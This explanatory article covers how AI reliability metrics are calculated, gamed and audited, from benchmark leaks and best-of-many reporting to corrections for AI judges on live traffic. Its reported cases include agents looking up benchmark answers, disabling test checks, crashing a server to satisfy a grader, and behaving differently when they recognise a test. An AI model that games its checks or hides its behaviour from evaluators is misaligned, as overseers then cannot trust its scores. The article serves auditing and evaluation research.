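# How AI reliability metrics resist gaming, and how evaluations can be audited

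## What a reliability score measures and what counts as gaming it

A reliability metric, or reliability score, is a number that summarises how often or how consistently an AI system does what it should. Companies can use it to decide whether a system is ready for their customers, regulators to decide what to permit, and insurers to decide what to charge. The score usually comes from the provider, the organisation that builds or serves the system. Once money or permission depends on the score, the provider gains from raising it even if the system doesn't change. Auditors, who check from outside the provider whether a score is true, therefore need to know how it was produced.

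Engineers defined reliability long before the term was applied to AI systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards institute NIST, cites the international definition that NIST uses, under which something is reliable if it can do its job "without failure" for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that such a definition assumes an agreed idea of failure, a known pattern of use and limits on the operating conditions. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software tools, may meet none of these assumptions if it works on the open web for anyone who asks. A customer-support system that applies one company's policies comes much closer to meeting them.

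Suppose a support assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. It answers questions, changes bookings and issues refunds, and no employee reviews its actions before they take effect. Its provider claims a failure rate of 1% and a serious-failure rate of 1 in 100,000. At those rates, 10,000 conversations a month go wrong, and 10 of those are serious failures, such as paying out a large sum in error or showing one customer another customer's data.

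### What reliability adds to accuracy

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right. Two assistants may both resolve 60% of requests and still differ greatly in practice. If one resolves the same 60% every time, its provider can find the kinds of request it cannot handle and send those to staff. If the other resolves any given request on six tries out of ten, nobody can tell beforehand which customers' requests will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, an essay for general readers, that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability concerns their nature.

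The Princeton group took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The first dimension is consistency, the tendency to behave the same way under the same conditions. The researchers run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and give the task a score of (2*p* − 1)². An assistant that correctly approves a refund in three of five runs gets 0.04 for that task. Four successes give 0.36, and five give 1. Zero successes also give 1, because an assistant that always fails is perfectly consistent. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, and the time and money it spent, across runs.

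Robustness is how well performance holds up under disturbance. The researchers make tools fail, change the format of the data or reword the request ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"). They divide the accuracy under disturbance by the accuracy without it and cap the result at 1.

A system is predictable if its stated confidence tells users when to trust it. The main metric here is the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) across all tasks. A wrong answer at 90% confidence lowers the score for its task by 0.81, while one at 30% confidence lowers it by 0.09. Misplaced confidence can be expensive, as when Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy ruled that out, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay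 damages.

Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks a rule of its job, such as verifying a caller's identity, and how severe the breach is. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the two. The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Even the separate safety score can look reassuring. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agent in second place broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about half the maximum, and still has a safety score of 0.97. By the same formula, the support assistant's ten serious failures a month would lower a perfect score by 0.00001, so its provider has to report them as a separate rate.

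### What the tests found

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require web browsing. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its tasks. They ran each task five times, tested five rewordings of it, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled technical faults well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded.

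On the current tracker, agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability, at 0.85, and the most reliable one gets 74.6% of tasks right. Reliability also varies with the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other.

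How much we can conclude from the "small improvement" is debatable. The narrow range is partly due to the scale. The least accurate agent, which fails five tasks in six, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen, because it fails so consistently. The researchers concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and that a straight line through their early results would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to be linear, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

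Newer models show the same gap between answering correctly once and answering correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from several providers 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four related questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, an assistant that handles only text might do better than these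 figures suggest.

### How a score comes about

A score is the product of six steps, and the provider of the support assistant has a hand in all of them.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, its instructions and its tools deal with the customer | The provider, along with any outside company that supplies the model |
| Inputs | Conversations or test questions enter the measurement | Customers write the conversations and benchmark makers the test questions; the provider chooses which to count |
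| Judge | A person, a program or an AI model marks each output as a success or a failure | The provider, unless it hands the job to an outsider |
| Calibration | Fixed settings, such as the threshold for "serious", turn the marks into countable results | The provider |
| Aggregation | A formula combines the results into a rate | The provider |
| Report | The 1% and the 1 in 100,000 appear in a contract or on a web page | The provider |

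In the Princeton study, the model makers control the models and the university controls almost everything after that, which makes the study useful for seeing how much the middle steps matter. To judge safety, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record of each task and rates every error from 0 to 10. The researchers then convert the rating into a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. A rating of 7 is high in the judge's instructions but medium in the conversion table, so it gets a weight of 0.5. If the table's boundary were a little lower, the same error would count twice as much. This isn't gaming, because the researchers published both scales. But the provider of the support assistant could also change its results by moving a threshold. If it raises the threshold for "serious" so that five of the ten cases drop below it, the serious-failure rate halves to 1 in 200,000, while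 the overall failure rate stays at 1%.

Calibration has two meanings in this field. Confidence calibration is how well an AI system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. Princeton University's *Methodology* page describes the usual check, which sorts tasks into ten bands by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of successes. Calibration can also mean adjusting the measuring instrument, as a shopkeeper calibrates a scale. This covers the settings in the fourth row of the table, and a calibration version is a label for one fixed set of them, including the choice of judge. The number of bands in the Princeton check is one of these settings. An assistant can have excellent confidence calibration on an instrument with badly chosen settings, or poor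 confidence calibration on an instrument with good ones.

### Gaming, improvement, error and chance

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, creating a false sense of security. Yet they also recommend the metrics to developers as targets. These positions are compatible only if gains on the metrics carry over to behaviour that nobody measures, and older evidence for that from image recognition is mixed. In work funded and summarised by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a Stanford team compared more than 500 models on five reliability metrics. Almost every change to the training raised one metric and did little for the others. The main exception was starting from a model with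 broad earlier training, which raised most of them together.

Gaming a metric means raising the score by changing what it measures or what the provider reports, without a matching improvement in the system. A provider that raises a score by making its assistant better at one thing is not gaming the metric, because the improvement is real, though narrow.

A real improvement and a gamed one can look identical from outside. Suppose the support assistant's serious failures fall from ten in one month to six in the next. The engineers may have repaired the refund tool, making customers safer. An update to the judge may have caused it to miss one type of data leak without anyone noticing. The provider may have raised the threshold for "serious" to get a better score. The drop may also be due to chance. If the true rate stays at ten a month and failures are independent, about one month in eight will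 have six or fewer.

More data can show whether the drop was luck. At the old rate, a year should bring about 120 serious failures, give or take 11, so a total of 72 would be very hard to explain by chance. An auditor can check whether the instrument changed by rescoring the old conversations with the new judge and settings. If the old month's count also drops to six, the instrument changed and the assistant probably did not. Neither check shows whether a change in the instrument was deliberate.

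Honest errors are common enough that auditors should expect them. The Princeton researchers' first formula for outcome consistency estimated variance incorrectly. For a task with four successes in five runs, it produced a negative number, which the program rounded up to 0. The corrected formula gives 0.36. Every task without a unanimous result got 0 for the same reason. Four outside readers independently noticed the mistake, and Princeton University published the correction with an explanation. Answer keys can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. Faulty keys especially distort measures of confidence calibration, because an agent that is right and sure of it looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Removing the faulty tasks raised predictability scores for almost all agents.

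Both of these mistakes mostly lowered scores, which benefited nobody. The direction of mistakes can help distinguish error from gaming. Honest mistakes are unlikely to consistently favour the provider, so a series of mistakes that all raise its score is suspicious, especially if the provider corrects them only after someone complains.

Sometimes the model's own behaviour also raises the score without doing the work the score stands for, even if the provider didn't intend it. When the Princeton researchers audited the software around their GAIA tests, they found a file with the correct answers in the directory open to the agent. File paths also contained the benchmark's name, which revealed that the task was a test. In many cases, the agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of GAIA and looked up the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked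 the common sites. Rules about disclosure and penalties can restrain a provider, but someone has to read the records of what a model did to find its shortcuts.

The main safeguards against gaming are three separate practices, with no single standard behind them. Measuring a system continuously on live traffic, the requests that real users send, makes it harder to prepare the system for the test. Declaring the calibration version lets outsiders see when a score moved because the measuring instrument changed. Outsiders can also check the provider's count against incident records, the logged or reported cases in which a system caused harm or nearly did.

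## How scores on fixed tests are inflated

A fixed test gives every system the same tasks and scores them by the same rules. This lets buyers and regulators compare systems directly, but it also lets providers prepare for a test that they know won't change. A provider may train on the answers, repeat the test until the result looks good, or build an agent that finds a weakness in the scoring.

### Answers that leak

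A test is contaminated if the system had access to the answers before or during it. Many benchmarks are on public web pages, and developers train models on huge collections of them, so a model can learn the answers by accident. Suppose the support assistant fails on 2% of requests that are new to it. If half the questions in a test were also in its training data, and it gets all of those right, the test will show a failure rate of 1%, as its provider claims, but the assistant will still fail on 2% of customers' new requests.

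Training a model on a test can hide a decline in its performance on new puzzles. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) trained a model on a 24-item test of grid puzzles and measured its loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The loss fell by 2.39 on the test items but rose by 1.50 on fresh puzzles.

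One remedy is to write new questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, up from 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra's training data might have included those vulnerabilities, OpenAI built another version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Such a test soon becomes outdated, since its questions can enter the next model's training data.

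Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test, as happened in the Princeton group's GAIA runs. NIST (2025) warns that this kind of cheating already causes problems for evaluators and may get worse as models become more capable. Scale AI, a company that tests other companies' models, caught some models searching for benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST. Cheating may not explain the whole drop, because Hugging Face may also have given the models some legitimate help.

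Users of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real bugs from open-source software, found agents searching the project's version history for later code. NIST found similar behaviour in its own logs. Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles, each solved by finding hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's GPT-5 found a published solution to one puzzle and submitted the flag from it. NIST identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models it tested.

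At least 0.3% of the Cybench logs contained a success that came from cheating, far below Scale AI's 15%. Evaluators therefore can't apply one benchmark's correction to another and have to check the logs of each test.

Cutting off the internet stops most lookups but can make a test less realistic. Agents in NIST's tests mostly used the internet to install software, and some consulted documentation. NIST now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in security tests install packages and visit a list of approved sites. It previously ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, then learned from other evaluators' published logs that they had run it offline, so the two sets of scores were not directly comparable.

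### Publishing the best of many attempts

A provider can inflate a score without seeing the answers by running the test several times and publishing the best result. On a test of 1,000 conversations, a support assistant with an independent 1% chance of failing each one will fail ten on average, but the count will vary from run to run. If the provider runs the test ten times, it has about an even chance of getting at least one run with five failures or fewer. It can then publish a failure rate of 0.5% or lower for an assistant whose true rate is 1%.

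*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a test of this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In March 2025, researchers submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena they were the same. The copies received different ratings, so a provider could have gained places by publishing only the higher rating.

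The researchers then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each a little better than the other on some benchmarks. Nine other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. Submitting different versions is closer to what a provider would do, but part of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality, unlike the gap between identical copies. Each experiment involved only one pair, so neither gives a good estimate of the typical advantage. The researchers' simulation shows that the advantage grows with the number of private variants a provider submits.

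Trying many variants and keeping the best is ordinary engineering, and it often produces a better system. The score is inflated when the provider publishes the same result it used to pick the winner, because a winning score usually includes some good luck. If the provider in the example ran the winning assistant once more, it should still expect ten failures. Evaluators can require a new run after the choice, or at least ask how many attempts came before the published one. They also need to watch for providers that calculate several versions of a metric and publish the most flattering one.

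### Agents that exploit the grader

Most agent benchmarks use a program to mark the results, and the program checks only what its designers thought to check. NIST calls it "grader gaming" when a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents disabled the checks that their code fixes had to pass. NIST's internal version of CVE-Bench asks agents to break into a server through a particular vulnerability. Some agents instead flooded the server with requests until it crashed, and the grader counted that as a success.

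NIST found successful grader gaming in 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs and at least 4% of the CVE-Bench logs. These are lower bounds, because reviewers can miss cases. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure how often models would cheat. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Rising scores from one generation of models to the next may therefore partly reflect better cheating.

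The way cheating is scored can greatly change a published result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes about half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to the technology news site eWEEK (2026). Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR (2026) does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

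Some models cheat more often than others, so a benchmark that gives credit for cheating also distorts comparisons between models. NIST points out that this disadvantages the models that most closely follow the intent of the instructions.

People can disagree about what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess engine, a program far stronger than any human player, in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the engine in none of five runs. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have read the original wording as permission. The sample is small and covers only one task, but the results suggest that unclear rules cause some of what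 evaluators record as cheating.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or was to blame. This definition is sensible for checking whether a score is accurate. If the support assistant gets credit for every conversation it closes, and closes conversations without solving the problem, its score is wrong regardless of how it interpreted the task.

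Clear rules still help. NIST's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned agents from looking up extra details about the vulnerability, although human researchers normally download the program's source code and NIST did not object to agents doing the same. The new instructions allow the download, forbid looking up existing attacks and warn that crashing the server without using the vulnerability counts as a failure. Evaluators then have to enforce the rules, or models that ignore them will benefit.

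Reading every log by hand takes too long, so NIST has several AI models review them first. It gives each model the intended solution and examples of what to flag. Each model gives every suspected case a confidence score from 1 to 10, and NIST reported the cases that averaged at least 5. While developing the system, NIST staff deliberately had the models flag too many cases, then checked the results by hand and refined the criteria. Starting with too many flags makes sense for rare behaviour, because people can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that no model flagged.

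Published logs let outsiders do the same. When users discovered that agents could find future code in SWE-bench's version history, they were able to review earlier submissions and assess how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

### Why a hidden test still leaks

A test can be gamed even if its questions and answers are secret, because each released score reveals a little about the answers. On a secret test with 100 yes-or-no questions, a contestant can submit a set of guesses, then change the first guess and submit again. If the score rises, the new guess is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for the other questions, the contestant can get a perfect score in at most 101 submissions without knowing what any of the questions were about.

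A provider can do something similar by accident. Its engineers try a change and keep it if the score on the hidden test goes up. Some of the changes they keep will be real improvements, but others will just happen to suit the questions in that test, and these accumulate over hundreds of attempts.

Mittal and Gupta measured how much an attacker could inflate its results on a hidden 200-item test by seeing only 8,000 scores from it. The attacker's apparent improvement on that test exceeded its improvement on fresh items by an average of 3.24, on a scale where the loss on any one item cannot exceed about 4.6.

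To judge whether a gap is too large to be chance, they used a standard bound. Suppose someone picks *N* models in advance and tests them all on *n* items, where the largest possible loss is *R*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's average loss on the test will be within

Δ = *R* × √(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*)

of its true average. For 8,000 models, 200 items, a largest loss of 4.6 and δ = 0.05, Δ is 0.82. An improvement is the difference between a starting score and a final score, and each can be off by Δ, so the threshold is 2Δ, or 1.64. The attacker beat it in all 20 repetitions. It could do so because the formula assumes that someone chose the 8,000 models beforehand, whereas the attacker chose each one after seeing the earlier scores.

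Mittal and Gupta then changed how much the attacker could learn from each submission.

| What the evaluator releases | Average gap | Repetitions in which the attacker beat 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score on the same 200 items every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| A score on a freshly drawn subset each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| A new score only if it clearly beats the previous best (the "Ladder") | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
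| A rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A single score, once | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

All four defences met the researchers' criterion, but drawing a fresh subset was much weaker than the others. It left a gap of 1.37, which is below the threshold but would still be a serious exaggeration in a published score. The other three left no inflation, though each has a drawback. Rounding and the Ladder hide small improvements, including real ones. Releasing a single score works well for a one-time approval but is useless to a regulator who wants to follow a system over several years.

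Larger tests are also harder to game. With the same number of submissions, the attack succeeded every time on tests of up to 800 items and never on tests of 3,200 or more. These results come from artificial grid puzzles and an attack simplified to one cell of the grid. A provider's engineers know much more about a test's subject than this attacker did, so these sizes are a poor guide to how large a real test should be.

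The same paper shows that rewards for improvement over time can be gamed if evaluators count gains but not losses. If they add every gain and subtract every loss, the total equals the difference between the first score and the last. If they count only the gains, a model can earn credit repeatedly by getting worse and then recovering. In the experiment, counting only gains produced a total of 1.42 for a model whose net change was −0.07. A contract that pays the provider of the support assistant a bonus for each better quarter, with no deduction for worse ones, has this flaw.

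### Choosing among equivalent versions

A provider that knows nothing about the hidden answers may still control which version of an item the grader sees. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem for platforms that recommend content, such as video sites. Safety metrics increasingly count as evidence under British and EU rules that a platform protects children. A platform can recaption a harmful video or reword a hateful post. If the program that scores content for harm gives the new version a lower score, the platform's result improves even though children see as much harmful content as before.

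The researchers assume that each version has a harm score between 0 and 1. The platform's overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by how often it recommends each version. The regulator accepts any platform with an overall score of 0.20 or less. Their example has four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item comes in an original and an altered version, which do equal harm.

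| Harmful item | Score of the original | Score of the altered version | Score of both after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

A platform that recommends only the altered version of the first item gets an average of 0.15 and passes, although everything it recommends is harmful. Direct scoring is manipulable because, whenever two equivalent versions have different scores, a platform can lower its average by replacing the higher-scoring version with the lower-scoring one. A lower average therefore doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

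A passing platform has an average score of at most 0.20. If every harmful version scores at least 0.10, then a harmful share *h* contributes at least 0.10 × *h* to that average, so *h* can be at most 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200%. No share can exceed 100%, so the regulator learns nothing about the harmful share from the platform's passing.

The repair is to group equivalent versions into a class and give each one the highest score in that class. The altered version of the second item then scores 0.85 instead of 0.10, and no harmful version scores below 0.85. The ceiling becomes 0.20/0.85 = 0.235, so at most 23.5% of a passing platform's recommendations can be harmful. When the researchers calculated the most profitable mix that would still pass, 7.4% of it was harmful, compared with 100% under direct scoring.

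Using the average score of each class would also make swapping pointless, but in this example it gives a looser ceiling of 0.421 and lowers the score of versions that the program had correctly recognised as dangerous. Burnat and Davidson prove that the maximum is the smallest correction that treats all equivalent versions alike and never lowers a score. This is because a shared score that is no lower than any original score must be at least as high as the highest one.

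The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- The auditor has published the classes, and the platform can neither renegotiate them nor invent versions outside them.
- All versions in a class are equally harmful, and the auditor has labelled the class correctly.
- The scoring program recognises at least one version in every harmful class. If the highest score in some class is only 0.05, the ceiling for the whole platform rises to 0.20/0.05 = 4, which is useless again.

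The second assumption is the hardest to meet. An auditor who links one wording to the next through a long chain of small changes may put a harmless sentence and a harmful one in the same class. Burnat and Davidson allow for such mistakes by adding an error term to the ceiling. They caution that high average agreement among the people who label the content isn't enough, because a platform can concentrate on the few versions the labelers got wrong. They tested the method only on synthetic data and don't claim it is ready for use on a real platform, but their mathematics does show precisely what an auditor would have to establish first.

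An auditor could apply this idea to the support assistant by writing each request in five ways and counting a failure if the assistant fails on any of them. The provider would then gain nothing from picking convenient wordings, but the measured failure rate would rise even for honest providers. If the assistant had an independent 1% chance of failing on each wording, it would fail on at least one of the five for 4.9% of requests, so this score can be compared only with others calculated the same way.

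### When a model recognises the test

All the methods described so far leave traces in the training data, the logs or the number of submissions. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to detect because the model may do nothing improper and may just behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described several signs that models recognise when they are being tested. Models looked for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate of awareness at 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% for experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they induced it. In those experiments, models that recognised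 a test looked safer than they were.

OpenAI has since found the opposite in six models, all of which did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The tests involved long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

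OpenAI's researchers then changed what they told the model. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the test's objective made a large one. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, SEIKOURI's commentary on the study, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings. It succeeded 18% of the time when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The model probably treated the genuine warnings as an attacker's tricks and ignored them.

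The experiment shows that stating an objective can change a test score. The evidence that mistaken objectives cause the whole gap between performance on tests and in real use is weaker, because it rests on a correlation across only six models. The danger for an auditor is that a provider could add one helpful sentence to the test instructions, leave it out of the product and publish a score that overstates how well the product works for customers.

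Evaluation awareness is difficult to track from one model to the next because researchers mostly rely on what models write in their reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware, or it may have recognised the tests as often but written about it less. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI says that awareness has grown with each generation of its models.

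Awareness of being tested has raised scores in some studies and lowered them in others, so an auditor can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Tests that hide what is being measured from both the model and its provider would help, but a model may still detect that a situation is artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers therefore take real conversations from a recent product, remove identifying details, keep only the beginning of each one and have the new model continue it. The model gets the kind of request that users really send, but no user receives its reply.

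## How reliability is measured on live traffic

Measuring on live traffic scores the replies that customers received, which is closer to real use than replaying old conversations. A provider can't train on questions that customers haven't asked yet, and it can't give a few test items special care when any conversation might be scored. But live traffic has no answer key, and serious failures are so rare that most samples contain none, so estimating a trustworthy failure rate takes more statistics than scoring a fixed test.

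### The procedure

The procedure combines ordinary survey sampling with a correction that statisticians developed for imperfect medical tests. Each of its six steps prevents some forms of gaming.

1. The provider logs every request, along with the reply, any actions the assistant took and the version of the system that produced them. With a complete log, the provider can't quietly drop bad conversations from the total. An auditor can compare the number of entries with an independent count, such as the number of conversations on a customer's bill.
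2. After the assistant has replied, a random draw decides which conversations enter the sample. Nobody knows at the time of the reply which ones will count, so the provider can't send those to a better model or have staff check them first. Random selection also keeps the provider from choosing easy conversations.
3. A judge marks each sampled conversation against a definition of failure that the provider fixed beforehand. The judge needs the whole record, including any refund in the payment system, so that the assistant gets no credit for merely closing a conversation.
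4. The provider or auditor measures how often the judge is wrong and corrects the rate. A lenient judge then no longer produces a better score.
5. The provider publishes the corrected rate with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. A perfect result on 100 conversations becomes "between 0% and 3%", so a small, lucky sample no longer looks impressive.
6. The provider repeats the measurement with new conversations on a schedule set in advance. It can't pick its best week, and engineers can't gradually learn the contents of a sample that they use only once.

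*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) develops the theory for agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. The evaluator must freeze the new version before drawing the sample. If anyone uses the result to adjust the agent, the adjusted version needs a new sample. Lonkar also measures the judge's errors on separate data. These rules have so far been tested only in simulation, but the reasoning applies equally to a product that human engineers update. If the provider of the support assistant changes it mid-month, that month's rate mixes two systems, and the log should allow an auditor to separate them.

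### Correcting for the judge's errors

People can read only a small share of 1,000,000 conversations a month, so providers often use an AI model as the judge. Two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and specificity is the share of good conversations it passes.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and the assistant fails in 1% of conversations. A sample of 10,000 conversations contains 100 failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 good conversations, which adds 198 false alarms. The flagged rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.88%, almost three times the true rate.

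The flagged rate is always the sum of these two groups:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the support assistant, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, or 1%. Without the correction, progress would be hard to see. If the engineers halved the failure rate to 0.5%, the flagged rate would fall only from 2.88% to 2.44%, because most flags are false alarms that the repair doesn't affect.

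The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI judges and added a confidence interval. In a simulation with a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

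Their interval is based on this variance:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate in *n* sampled conversations, *r* is the true failure rate, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. People have labelled *m*₀ good conversations and *m*₁ failed ones to measure the judge's errors. When *r* is 1%, the specificity term is multiplied by 0.98 and the sensitivity term by 0.0001, so almost all of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its specificity. If the provider used a specificity of 0.98 when the true value was 0.99, it would underestimate the number of failures. A flagged rate of 2.88% would give a failure rate of 2.1% with a specificity of 0.99, and a negative one with 0.97.

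Few evaluators know their judge's error rates that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a careful use of the correction, in which GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs from different reviewers of scientific papers into similar and not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Because the specificity estimate rests on only 94 pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. If the specificity of the support assistant's judge were that uncertain, the judge might wrongly flag anywhere from 1% to 9% of good conversations, and evaluators could not tell whether the assistant's true failure rate was 1%.

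The table shows roughly how precisely different methods would measure that 1%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| People judge 1,100 random conversations | 1% ± 0.6 points |
| The AI judges 10,000; people label 1,000 good and 100 failed conversations to measure its errors | 1% ± 1.0 points |
| The same, but people label 10,000 good conversations | 1% ± 0.5 points |
| The AI judges 10,000; people label 1,100 random conversations, and a statistician combines the two | 1% ± 0.5 points |

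With 1,100 human labels available, the provider would do better to have people judge live conversations directly than to use all the labels to correct the AI judge. Lee and colleagues find that AI judges have the greatest advantage when about half of the outputs are correct. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested would have beaten human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to do so. For the support assistant, the AI judge would need a specificity above about 0.993 to beat human labels alone.

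The last method in the table is a form of prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the conversations, and an AI judge flags failures in both the labelled and the unlabelled ones. The estimate starts with the failure rate that people found in the sample. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled conversations and its flag rate on the labelled ones. The fraction is smaller for a worse judge, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate.

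The two approaches fail in different circumstances. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw marks and 33 points behind after correction using the 1978 formula with shared error rates, with an interval that clearly excluded a tie. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates when the judge is weak. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

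The provider of the support assistant would repeat this mistake if it replaced the underlying model and kept the old error rates. Lee and colleagues, however, prefer the 1978 formula because prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the labels come from an old batch with a different failure rate from today's traffic. Labelling a new random sample of the current system's conversations in every period avoids both problems. This costs more, but without it an auditor has to assume that the judge is stable. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and saying whether the evaluator measured them on the same model.

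### The cost of showing that a failure is rare

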